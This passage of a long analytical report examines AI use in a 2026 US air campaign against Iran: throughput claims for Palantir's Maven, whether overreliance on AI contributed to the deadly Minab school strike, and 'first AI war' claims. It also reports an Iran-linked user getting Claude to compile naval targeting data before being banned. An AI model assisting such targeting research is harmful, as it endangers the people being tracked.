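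An exercise is also easier than a war because nobody shoots back and the targets are on a practice range. A cell that runs for a few days can manage with fewer people than one that works around the clock for weeks, which needs several shifts. Probasco's team saw company engineers helping soldiers use the software, but the study doesn't say whether the 20 people included any of them.

The 2003 cell may have handled a modest number of targets. US and allied aircraft attacked 842 "time-sensitive" and "dynamic" targets in about a month, or 28 a day, just over one an hour. If the corps matched that rate, it was impressive for 20 people but far below 1,000 decisions an hour. This is a guess, because Probasco gives no target count for either cell.

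Matching the speed of 2003 wouldn't show that the decisions were good. Artificial Bureaucracy gives the example of Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, who recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders. The bombs were precise, but the intelligence was wrong, so none of the strikes killed the intended person.

Baker also cites a study of time-sensitive targeting in that war by Lt. Col. John Fyfe. Shifts led by British officers, who worked more slowly and under stricter rules, had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. Such incidents are rare, so this could partly be luck. Still, a test that measured only speed would have ranked the British shifts below the American ones.

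Another study found a smaller reduction in staff. According to Hvylya's summary of an article in The Economist, Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, described classified research in which staffs using Maven needed a tenth as many people to plan a war as large as the one in Iraq. That would reduce 2,000 people to 200, not 20. Both results could be right, because planning a whole war involves much more than handling urgent targets, and O'Callaghan said Maven had improved since. For a large headquarters, one-tenth is probably the better estimate.

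### The pace of one officer

Van Roo's *Measuring the Machines that Kill* gives an older figure for individuals: a senior targeting officer could process 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. Van Roo cites Probasco's study and an encyclopedia article, but the figure isn't in the study. He doesn't explain who measured it or what "processing" involved.

The officer's time per target would have fallen from two minutes to 45 seconds. At that pace, 13 officers could make 1,000 decisions an hour. But 34 officers could do the same without Maven, so reaching the goal depends on staffing as well as software. The gain of about 2.7 times is also much smaller than the hundredfold gain suggested by the 20-person cell. The difference makes sense if Maven mostly saves work that others do before a target reaches the officer.

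Van Roo complains that public claims about Maven are overwhelmingly about the number of decisions and that nobody measures the risk of language models smoothing over gaps in old data. He runs a company that sells AI to the Pentagon, so he is hardly an opponent of the technology. He proposes comparing the quality of staff's targeting with and without a language model in a fixed amount of time, and comparing how often a model and human reviewers under time pressure miss protected sites. The results would matter more at higher speeds. If one decision in 100 is wrong, an officer who makes 30 an hour will make a mistake about every three hours, while a staff that makes 1,000 an hour will make ten mistakes an hour.

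### The estimates in Katrina Manson's book

Manson's book on Project Maven contains the largest claims about daily output. CSIS traces one of them to an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who said that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. By this account, output rose from under 100 targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision, and then to 5,000 with language models.

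Accounts of the book differ on what happens to those targets. According to GZERO Media, Maven could "process" 1,000 a day, and later 5,000. The review *Point, click, destroy* says that language models allow America to "identify and hit" 5,000. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 targets a day*, which summarizes an excerpt in WIRED, also describes US forces "hitting" the targets.

"Process" is much more plausible, because CENTCOM never reported striking anything like 5,000 targets in a day in Iran. A US-led air force without Maven carried out more than 600 attacks a day in 2003, so "under 100" can't have been the limit for the whole military, though it might have been for one staff.

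| Rate | Per hour | Per day | Time to reach 13,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army goal: decisions, including rejections (Probasco) | 1,000 | 24,000 | 13 hours |
| Targets processed with language models (GZERO Media) | 208 | 5,000 | 2.6 days |
| Targets processed with computer vision alone (GZERO Media) | 42 | 1,000 | 13 days |
| Potential targets found for Ukraine on one day in 2022 (*Point, click, destroy*) | 11 | 260 | 50 days |
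| Targets struck in Iran (CENTCOM) | 14 | 342 | 38 days |

Even the estimate of 5,000 a day is only about a fifth of the 24,000 decisions a staff would make at 1,000 an hour around the clock. The two rates would match if the staff worked at that speed for five hours a day.

The official's agency produces Maven's computer-vision models, and none of these accounts describes a test behind the estimate. The fivefold gain is harder to explain. Manson said in a podcast, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), that language models "aren't finding the targets through computer vision" but speed up the processes that allow a quick decision. To make targeting five times faster, they would have to remove four-fifths of the time that targeting still took with computer vision. This is possible if staff spent most of that time reading reports and filling in forms, but not if they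 spent most of it on legal review and approval.

Manson is more cautious about AI's role in the Iran campaign than some of the book's readers. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* says that AI systems made the pace of the first day possible, but Manson told Hendrix that the first day's 1,000 targets don't "have to be because of AI".

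## What part AI played in the Minab school strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab was one of about 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day. Most of the evidence suggests it was hit because of an old database entry that nobody had corrected. It is less clear whether AI made people more likely to miss the mistake, and the Pentagon has withheld the results of the inquiry that might resolve this.

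### The attack and the dead

The first missile hit the school between about 11:15 and 11:20 a.m., a little over an hour after CENTCOM announced the bombing campaign. Airwars (2026) collected accounts from survivors, several of whom described a second missile within a minute. Iran's Education Ministry said there were three missiles. The school had started sending children home because of the war, but parents had half an hour or less to fetch them. Staff moved some of the remaining children to the prayer room for safety, but a missile hit that room too.

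The weapon was almost certainly a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that, of the countries in this war, only the US is known to have. Munitions experts identified its fragments from photographs. A video that the research group Bellingcat located shows a Tomahawk hitting the Revolutionary Guard (IRGC) compound next door, with smoke already rising from near the school. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* notes that a map the Pentagon showed on 4 March marked a US strike where Minab lies. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran on 7 March. In July he conceded that a US mistake was possible but suggested, without giving evidence, that pictures of the missile fragments could be "AI generated", according to Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

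The school building was once part of the compound, an IRGC navy base. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a New York Times report of 11 March by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, found that the school was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the school disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

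The Post also said the school might still have links to the IRGC navy, and Adm. Cooper told the House on 19 May that the school "is an active IRGC base". Even if the IRGC ran the school for its members' children, it would not have been a lawful target under the laws of war unless someone was using it for military purposes, and no official has presented evidence of that.

The death tolls differ mainly because the early ones were too high.

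| Source of the count | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, cited by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian officials in March, cited by Barnes and colleagues | At least 175 | Most |
| Minab's prosecutor, 9 April | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars, October | 157 to 168 | 123 to 125 |

The prosecutor counted 156 dead: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. This replaced an earlier official total of 168, which some reports seem to have misstated as 168 children. Iran had little to gain from lowering the number, and Airwars found independent sources for 152 of the 156. Airwars' minimum count is 157, all identified by name, so the true total is probably close to that. Many reports call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school, but boys studied on the ground floor, and more boys than girls died.

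### How the explanation changed

The military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). By 11 March a preliminary inquiry had concluded that US forces hit it by mistake. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, which an official expected to take months and include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who fired, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026).

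Investigators considered from the start whether AI models or "data crunching programs" had caused the mistake, Barnes and colleagues reported. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was an unlikely cause and that a common kind of human error was more likely. They also said the findings were preliminary and that they didn't yet know why nobody had double-checked the old data.

A week later, Albergotti (2026) gave a firmer account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the thousands of people who study satellite photos and build target lists before a war. But the formal investigation had barely begun, and his description of how the school got onto the list relies largely on how the US usually chooses targets.

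The investigator, a general from outside CENTCOM whom the Pentagon has not named, submitted a first version of the report in April. In July CNN reported two further failures: senior commanders had bypassed warnings that their intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, and nobody had ordered the last stage of the usual review after the strike.

That review, called battle damage assessment, has three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target, and analysts finished them within a week. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) normally reviews all relevant imagery and other intelligence. According to Cohen, this stage had not begun by early July. One official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Cohen's other sources said the two could have been done at the same time, and that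 CENTCOM had withheld interviews that could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes while they were still bombing Iran.

In September, Bloomberg published an investigation citing officials involved in the unreleased inquiry. According to a summary by Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the officials said flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. Erfan's headline greatly overstates this, since AI is only one of the four causes and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything. Iranian state television's website also covered the findings in *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (Press TV, 2026).

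The March and September accounts conflict less than they appear to. The officials in March were addressing whether technology had caused the mistake. If an analyst skipped a check because the software seemed to have done it, that would be a human error, but AI would still be part of the explanation. The September account deserves more weight because investigators had interviewed the people involved by then. However, both accounts rely on anonymous officials, who may have wanted to protect either the Pentagon's AI program or the commanders who approved the target.

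### From a database entry to a missile

The mistake began with the database. Barnes and colleagues reported that the DIA's "target coding" still labeled the school building as military when the agency passed it to CENTCOM, and that CENTCOM officers used that data to create the coordinates. The missiles therefore probably hit where the officers intended.

The military's main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The Iranian navy was also a low priority for the DIA, which paid more attention to Iran's missiles and to China and North Korea.

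This part of the chain does not require AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to locate the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency and mistakenly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the target. The US strike on the embassy killed three people. Military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because "our workforce has been spread thin".

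In 2019 an analyst recorded that the naval facility in Minab seemed to have become a school, but the digital tool the analyst used was not connected to the target database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years and never corrected the entry. Sen. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that they continued to revalidate the school as a legitimate target (Kaine 2026).

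The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the sports field and colored walls were already there, so old imagery can't be the whole explanation. Either the reviewers had an image that showed a school and didn't recognize it, or they trusted the label and hardly looked at the image.

The analyst's note could have been lost even without AI, and fairly simple software could have prevented that by connecting the systems and copying the comment from one into another. Maven's main purpose is to combine such scattered records, but none of the published accounts establishes whether the analyst's tool was among its sources.

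The military had more chances to catch the error shortly before the war. According to Albergotti, reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Commanders can also ask for target vetting, an optional check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it's unclear whether CENTCOM asked for it. According to Just Security, officers used the DIA's data without checking it against current imagery or intelligence.

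Three sources told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly prompted staff to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Senior commanders went ahead anyway for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

A rough calculation suggests that there was enough time to check the targets. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a target's record with a recent satellite image, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day and about 16,000, roughly the whole list for Epic Fury, in 16 days. The US spent 30 days moving forces to the region, and Barnes and colleagues report that the DIA and its imagery counterpart have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's commands. Many targets would take longer to check, and those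 analysts had other work. Still, the strike came on the first day and hit a building that hadn't moved in decades, so software did not force people to decide in seconds whether to hit it.

AI could still have contributed by making the target list longer. If Maven helped staff find more targets than they could recheck, commanders would have had a stronger reason to ignore the warnings. But they could have felt the same pressure with a list compiled by hand over ten years. None of CNN's sources is reported to have blamed AI for the rush.

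AI matters most in the overreliance that officials described to Bloomberg. Erfan writes that staff depended on an AI targeting system for work that once took human analysts hours. Staff may have expected Maven to flag an outdated record and taken the lack of a warning to mean the record was sound. CNN's account suggests a different problem, in which warnings appeared and commanders overrode them. Both could have happened, for example if one system displayed the alerts and staff worked mainly in another. CNN's sources did not say that the platform with the alerts was Maven.

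Palantir can fairly say that it did not write the wrong entry, since the DIA oversees both the old target database and its replacement. But Palantir and the officials who commissioned Maven would share some responsibility for the software's design if it displayed the Minab entry without its date or the analyst's note. They would bear much less if it displayed a clear warning. The company's public response has been more general. Shyam Sankar, for example, has speculated that better technology prevents such harm.

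The last factor is the loss of staff whose job was to protect civilians. In 2022, a year after a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm. It put specialists in military commands and set up a center to support them. The Trump administration abandoned much of the plan, according to Talking Points Memo's *The US Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, and CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one. Erfan lists the "gutted" civilian-protection office among the causes of the strike.

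Nine more people could not have rechecked every target, but they might have searched the list for schools and hospitals, which is a much smaller job. But the Minab entry stayed wrong even while the program was running, from 2022 to 2024. The cuts removed one more chance to catch a mistake that better-staffed offices had already missed. The cuts had nothing to do with AI unless officials made them because they thought software could do the work, and I know of no evidence for that.

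### Did AI choose the school, miss it or make people careless?

The claim that AI chose the school has the weakest support. Klare writes that, according to a preliminary CENTCOM assessment, staff had added the site to an "AI-generated target list" without adequate supervision, but he also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Barnes and colleagues describe the preliminary findings in much more detail and mention no such list. They report that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers.

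The history of the site also counts against this claim. The US had classified the building as a naval facility by 2019, years before Claude existed. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably long been on CENTCOM's lists as a deliberate target. Reuters found that the attack hit at least six other buildings in the compound, as one would expect if planners were working through an old file on a base.

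Maven may still have moved the compound up the target list. If the compound was among the hundreds of targets that Maven and Claude reportedly suggested before the war, AI may have influenced when, or even whether, US forces struck it. Maven's unpublished records from February would show this.

There is better support for the claim that AI failed to catch the error, although "failed" may be the wrong word if nobody used it to check the target. Albergotti reports that reviewers who notice something odd can send a target for a computer-vision check, which compares old and new images for changes. Such a program could detect changes like a new wall and a painted sports field. It is unclear whether anyone requested the check. If the reviewers saw nothing odd, they would have had no reason to request it, so the procedure was least likely to help with mistakes that people had missed.

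Albergotti overestimates AI in concluding that it would have been unlikely to make this mistake, which a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have prevented. US forces already had Maven, and the school was still on the target list. A language model summarizing the file would probably have repeated the word "naval" if the file contained it.

But he is right that a search could have helped. Reuters found the school in a local business listing, with photographs of the children on its website. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anything suspicious to a person. This would hardly need AI, since a program could list every target within 100 meters of a school, clinic or mosque on the map. It would produce many false alarms in a city and miss schools that aren't on the map, but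 it would probably have listed the school in Minab.

The third claim, that trust in AI weakened human checks, is the most plausible account of how AI contributed. It is the only one that officials involved in the full inquiry have reportedly endorsed, and it fits research on automation bias. It would also explain why people might check less carefully even when they had time.

But the public evidence for it is thin. The information released about the overreliance doesn't show which check staff skipped, who skipped it or what they believed the software had done. Staff had also failed to correct the entry in several reviews since 2019, and at least the earliest of these can't have involved today's Maven. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two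 decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He also said a command has no excuse for not verifying its intelligence.

Investigators could test the third claim by comparing Minab with other old entries on the first day's list. If officers spent less time on targets that Maven presented as complete, or asked for new imagery less often, trust in the software probably mattered. If they neglected all old entries equally, including those they handled outside Maven, haste and poor habits would be the better explanation. From the evidence, I think the strike could easily have happened without AI, but AI may have made it somewhat more likely.

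### Responses and the unpublished report

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). This is believable, because Claude ran on classified networks and the company would not necessarily see what officers asked it. Anthropic therefore can't tell the public whether its model was involved. The Russian state outlet RT reported that Amodei said using Claude in the strike would not have crossed the company's "red lines" (*Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*). That follows from the terms Anthropic had defended against the Pentagon, which did not prohibit a strike that a person approved based on an incorrect record.

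Members of Congress asked less about AI as more details came out. In March, more than 120 Democratic members asked Hegseth how much the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran, and whether the Pentagon would investigate the school attack as a war crime. By July they were asking about databases and procedures, in two letters that do not mention AI. In the first, dated 13 July, 25 Democratic senators demanded the complete report within a week, along with a public version and a plan to prevent a repetition (U.S. Senate, 2026). They wrote that, if the reports were true, this was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. Kaine sent the second on 24 July, with seven questions, including how analysts can report doubts about a target and who still had to approve the report.

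Cooper has not accepted responsibility on behalf of the US. On 19 May he told the House that the Minab attack "correlated with a US strike". He also said he and his staff had spent the previous weekend looking into 39 incidents described in a newspaper article, and that the other 38 had not involved US munitions. This was some progress, since five days earlier he had said CENTCOM had investigated no allegation except Minab. But a weekend is very little time to investigate 38 incidents in a country where CENTCOM can't visit the sites.

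Human Rights Watch argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. In a statement made soon after the attack and not based on an inquiry, UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, called the killing of pupils at a school a grave violation of international humanitarian law. ProPublica reported that UN human rights experts had called for an investigation into whether the strike was illegal.

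The Pentagon's report was nearly finished for months before the midterm elections. In July Trump told Fox News that he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report". In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the Pentagon would withhold the report until after 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported the same plan. A month after the elections, the Pentagon had apparently still not released the report.

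Iran says it has submitted evidence about the strike to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026). Governments can usually claim immunity from such suits, so the judges may never examine what the targeting staff saw on their screens.

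## Whether this was the first AI war

Shyam Sankar of Palantir predicted on Bloomberg TV in March that people would remember the campaign as the first large combat operation that AI had "driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive", according to Small Wars Journal. "Driven" is a much bigger claim than "enhanced", which would be true even if software had only saved the staff a few hours. Journalists often left out such qualifications. GZERO Media called the conflict "the first artificial intelligence war", and Bateman and Manson introduced their podcast by calling it the first full-scale AI war the US has fought.

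The phrase could mean that this was:

- the first war in which anyone used AI in combat
- the first in which AI helped choose targets
- the first large campaign that a military organized around AI
- the first with language models
- the first in which machines attacked without a human decision

Only the claim about language models fits the war with Iran well. US forces had already spent years using AI in combat and to find targets. Israel's war in Gaza could reasonably be called the first campaign organized around AI. There is also no public evidence that any machine selected a target on its own in Iran.

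### Combat use before 2026

By a very loose definition of AI, the US was using it in war in the 1960s, when computers predicted the movements of truck convoys in Laos. Today most people mean deep neural networks by "AI", and the Pentagon first tried to use those in a combat zone with Project Maven. Allen (2017) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that analysts began using Maven's algorithms on drone missions against the Islamic State in early December 2017.

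Experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a problem where mistakes would not cost lives, and counting cars in drone video seemed to qualify. Allen pointed out that the same video could help determine whether a person was taking part in the fighting and was therefore open to attack. Writing only weeks after the start, Allen also reported that the first users strongly praised the algorithms, though the operators in Somalia who disconnected theirs evidently disagreed. The software still spread quickly, reaching more than 60 sites in 2018, including at least eight in Afghanistan, according to Kraus.

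In the raid at Barisha in October 2019, two men died in an attack on a vehicle that only Maven had detected. The ground commander made the decision, as officials say people did for strikes in Iran, but the attack might not have happened without the software. This counts as AI helping to choose a target, more than six years before Epic Fury.

Shabibi notes that Maven's role at Barisha became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book, and that the number of strikes it aided in Iraq and Syria is still secret. Other militaries keep similar secrets, so any claim about a "first" is about the first publicly known case.

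In 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian targets for Ukraine. It passed on each one as a "point of interest", a term meant to avoid implying that the US was fighting Russia. Kraus writes that the corps often included the elevation, the time and a slightly imprecise location. On some days it sent 70 points of interest, and on its busiest day 267. Ukraine also has its own AI. Chatham House quotes a Ukrainian deputy defense minister as saying that this AI analyzes more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month and puts targets on a map.

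On 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked seven facilities in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a deadly attack on US personnel in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, said machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets, according to Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024) reports the same interview and includes Yemen in its headline.

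Bloomberg reported more than 85 strikes, while CENTCOM (2024) counted more than 85 targets. It is unclear how many of them the algorithms affected, especially since a spokesperson later said the military couldn't tell which airstrikes had used AI. But two years before Epic Fury began, Moore, who worked for the command that would run it, said openly that AI was helping to choose the command's targets.

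### Gaza and the campaign organized around AI

The Israeli military claimed the label long before Palantir did. It called its May 2021 operation in Gaza the first AI war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *The AI game changer*. A senior Israeli intelligence officer said then that AI had been "a key component and power multiplier" for the first time, in a quotation reprinted by The EurAsian Times. Klabin's *AI is everywhere since October 7* reported that after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, many people gave the label to the new war in Gaza instead. In September 2025, a former senior Israeli officer told The Jerusalem Post that the first AI war was the one Israel was then fighting.

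Arab Reform Initiative's *AI and the US-Israel-Iran War* summarizes reporting by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian on Israel's best-known targeting systems. The Gospel, also called Habsora, generates and ranks buildings and other sites to attack. Lavender identifies suspected militants, and "Where's Daddy?" monitors when they are at home.

Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* cites a former Israeli chief of staff as saying that one system could generate about 100 targets a day, where the military had previously produced about 50 a year. That is about 700 times the earlier rate, but the comparison may be between slow peacetime work and a staff at war. At 100 a day, the system would have supplied only 2,300, or about a fifth, of the 11,000 targets Israel struck in Gaza in the first 23 days of the 2023 war. The others could have come from old lists, analysts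 or other software, or the system may have become faster.

How much Israeli officers relied on these systems is also disputed. Chatham House notes that the Israeli military told reporters the systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza* (Serhan, 2024) reports that some officers said they sometimes deferred to programs that suggested targets. RUSI, a British defense think tank, thought it unlikely that any military was using an AI as sophisticated and autonomous as Habsora was said to be.

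Whether Gaza or Iran was the first AI war depends on what "organized around AI" means. Gaza has the better claim if it means that AI supplied the targets. The software's main contribution there was reportedly to find new targets for an air force that used to run out of them, whereas many of the targets in Iran were fixed sites that planners had listed in advance. Iran may have the better claim if the phrase means that one AI-equipped platform connected most of the staff's work, because Maven could manage the work on each target from detection to damage report. However, CENTCOM has not disclosed how many of its targets went through Maven.

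Tech Brew says Iran wasn't the first war to involve AI, but is the first in which AI seems to be "essentially running the show". Part of its evidence is the Army exercise's comparison of 20 people with 2,000, but nobody has shown that CENTCOM's staff shrank like this in Iran.

The International Institute for Counter-Terrorism's *Operational Integration of AI and Cyber* similarly claims that AI moved from optional support to the core of how the US and Israel designed the campaign. SETA's *The Iran Case and Evolution of AI in Battlefield Operations* instead describes the war as a more visible and intensive use of methods that militaries had already tested in Ukraine and Gaza. SETA's description fits the evidence better, because the campaign's size alone doesn't make it a new kind of war.

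### Language models

The strongest reason to call the war with Iran the first AI war is that Maven could use a leading language model throughout the 38 days. Nobody has documented this in an earlier air campaign of comparable size.

Even so, it may not have been the first US operation with such a model. International Business Times Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* says that Maven included Claude and other language models by 2025, when CENTCOM bombed Yemen for 52 days. Maven also reportedly supported the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026, but Kraus, who mentions that raid, doesn't say whether a language model was involved. To settle this, the Pentagon would have to publish when CENTCOM's officers first had Claude in their version of Maven and what they asked it.

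If hacking counts as combat, the first AI war began even earlier. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that an Iran-linked group had used ChatGPT to research the controllers that run industrial machinery, according to Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026).

The evidence therefore supports only the narrow claim that this was the first large air campaign in which a military is publicly known to have had a leading language model in its main targeting software. The model's presence there doesn't show how important it was.

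### Machines that attack on their own

Drones used in Ukraine are a better reason to call that conflict the first AI war than anything used in Iran is for the 2026 campaign. In June 2025 Ukrainian air defenses brought down an upgraded Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia was using. Recorded Future reports that it carried an Nvidia computer and a thermal camera, which could let it recognize a target and steer toward it without GPS. The wreckage isn't enough to tell whether an operator had already picked the target. If an operator had, then a person decided to attack and the AI aimed the drone.

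The US used a similar drone, LUCAS, against Iran. It costs about $35,000 and is a copy of the Shahed. *The First AI War*, from the Indian defense institute MP-IDSA, says that LUCAS has AI for autonomous and swarm maneuvers. But a drone can fly in formation by itself toward coordinates that a person chose, and no public report shows a LUCAS selecting its own target. Even a confirmed case in Iran would not necessarily be the first, because some much older weapons, such as Israel's Harpy, can attack a radar that no operator has picked.

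The table compares the main cases. All of them involved AI in combat.

| Case | What the AI did | Helped choose targets? | Campaign organized around AI? | Language model? | Attacked without a human decision? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US in Iraq, Syria and Somalia, from December 2017 | Labeled objects in drone video | Sometimes | No | No | No | Allen; Shabibi |
| US raid at Barisha, October 2019 | Detected a vehicle that people had missed | Yes | No | No | No | Shabibi |
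| Israel in Gaza, May 2021 | Analyzed intelligence | Probably | Israel suggested so | None reported | None reported | The EurAsian Times |
| US support for Ukraine, 2022 | Found Russian targets | Yes | No | None reported | No | Kraus |
| Israel in Gaza, from October 2023 | Listed and ranked people and buildings | Yes | Arguably | Unclear | None reported | Arab Reform Initiative |
| US in Iraq and Syria, February 2024 | Narrowed down possible targets | Yes | No | None reported | No | Bloomberg News |
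| Russian drone in Ukraine, June 2025 | Could recognize a target and steer toward it | Possibly | No | No | Possibly | Recorded Future |
| US in Iran, 2026 | Combined intelligence and recommended targets | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No evidence | Klare |

### Israel's and Iran's use of AI in this war

Israel may have relied on AI as much as the US did. An Israeli official told Ynetnews that the use of AI in this war was unprecedented, and that it helped the air force plan and coordinate strikes in Iran and Lebanon. One system, Tashan, identifies missile launchers immediately after they fire, so that aircraft can find them quickly.

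Israel also has a counterpart to Maven's shared map. Col. Rotem Bashi, who commands the military's Matzpen software unit, told Ynetnews in *Seconds that save lives* that everyone from headquarters to the pilot now has "the same system with the same data". The unit's work covers strike approval and damage assessment, according to All Israel News. These officials were praising their own systems and gave no error rates.

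AI may also have helped Israel find Iran's leaders. Ynetnews' *The first AI war?* cites a +972 investigation that found Israel used AI to analyze the phone and communications networks of senior Iranian officials before killing Khamenei and dozens of others. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a much broader effort over several years, in which the spy agency Mossad recruited human sources and Unit 8200 ran cyber operations. Shortly before the attack, Israel learned that a meeting planned for the evening had moved to the morning, which an informant or a single intercepted message could have revealed. Arab Reform Initiative found no documented proof that Israel used Lavender or the Gospel in Iran.

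Iran used AI mainly for propaganda and hacking, as far as outsiders can tell. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, describes a network of 47 fake accounts that spread AI-generated videos of American funerals and distressed soldiers. The videos drew more than 40 million views, and hundreds of them probably came from two or three prompts. In April the hacking group Ababil of Minab reportedly used ChatGPT to refine a script for deleting the databases of an American vehicle-tracking service.

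There is much less evidence of AI in Iran's weapons. Before the war, Iranian commanders often advertised AI-guided missiles, but their wartime statements emphasized hypersonic weapons and large salvos. As of 1 June, no public examination of a downed Iranian drone had found AI components like those in the Russian one. Recorded Future thinks Russia may have supplied such drones, but says nobody has confirmed it. The company has a commercial reason to emphasize AI threats, which makes its caution more convincing.

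Iran-linked users did turn to Claude, the same model that the US had in Maven. In September Anthropic reported that it had banned an "Iran-nexus" user who was using Claude to compile "targeting handbooks" on US naval forces. Schuler (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data* that the user built software to collect public data and track ships. The material included names of US personnel from photo captions, the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, and scripts for searching commercial satellite images. The user also had Claude research known security flaws in shipboard equipment.

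The Jerusalem Post's *Tehran used Claude to target US Navy, Israeli individuals* attributes this to Tehran, but "Iran-nexus" could also describe a contractor or a sympathizer. Neither article dates the activity or connects it to an attack. Public data is also limited because a warship can turn off its transponder. Still, an outsider with an ordinary account and far worse data was apparently asking Claude for the kind of help that US officers could get from it on a classified network.

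### Who gains from the label

The phrase "first AI war" is advertising for Palantir. In the interview where Sankar made the prediction, he also urged the US to field 154 variants of LUCAS, arguing that it built 154 types of aircraft in the Second World War and perhaps ten of them mattered. The Israeli military had a similar interest in 2021, because a successful "AI war" helped to justify its ongoing plan to become a "smart army" and use AI to enlarge its list of targets.

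Iran uses the same idea against the US. In November it accused the US of using Maven and Claude in military operations and demanded accountability, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026). The basic charge is true, but it doesn't make AI responsible for any particular death.

The label could also suit American commanders. If people believe that AI ran the war, they may see the Minab strike as a software failure and pay less attention to the officers who reportedly overrode warnings about old intelligence.

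## Spending and contracts after the war began

The Pentagon made most of the deals for the AI used in the Iran campaign before the war began. By the fall of 2025 it had raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract, licensed the software to the Marine Corps and signed an agreement with Anthropic. During the war it ordered that Maven be given a permanent place in the budget and began replacing Anthropic's Claude, but it made both decisions for reasons other than the war.

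Reports on this spending mix several kinds of figures. A contract ceiling is the most the Pentagon may order, and it can order much less. A budget request is what the administration asks Congress for, and an appropriation is what Congress grants, which is spent later. The public figures for Maven are almost all ceilings or requests. Because the Pentagon has long classified the program's budget, outsiders can't easily tell how much it has paid Palantir.

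### What was already under way

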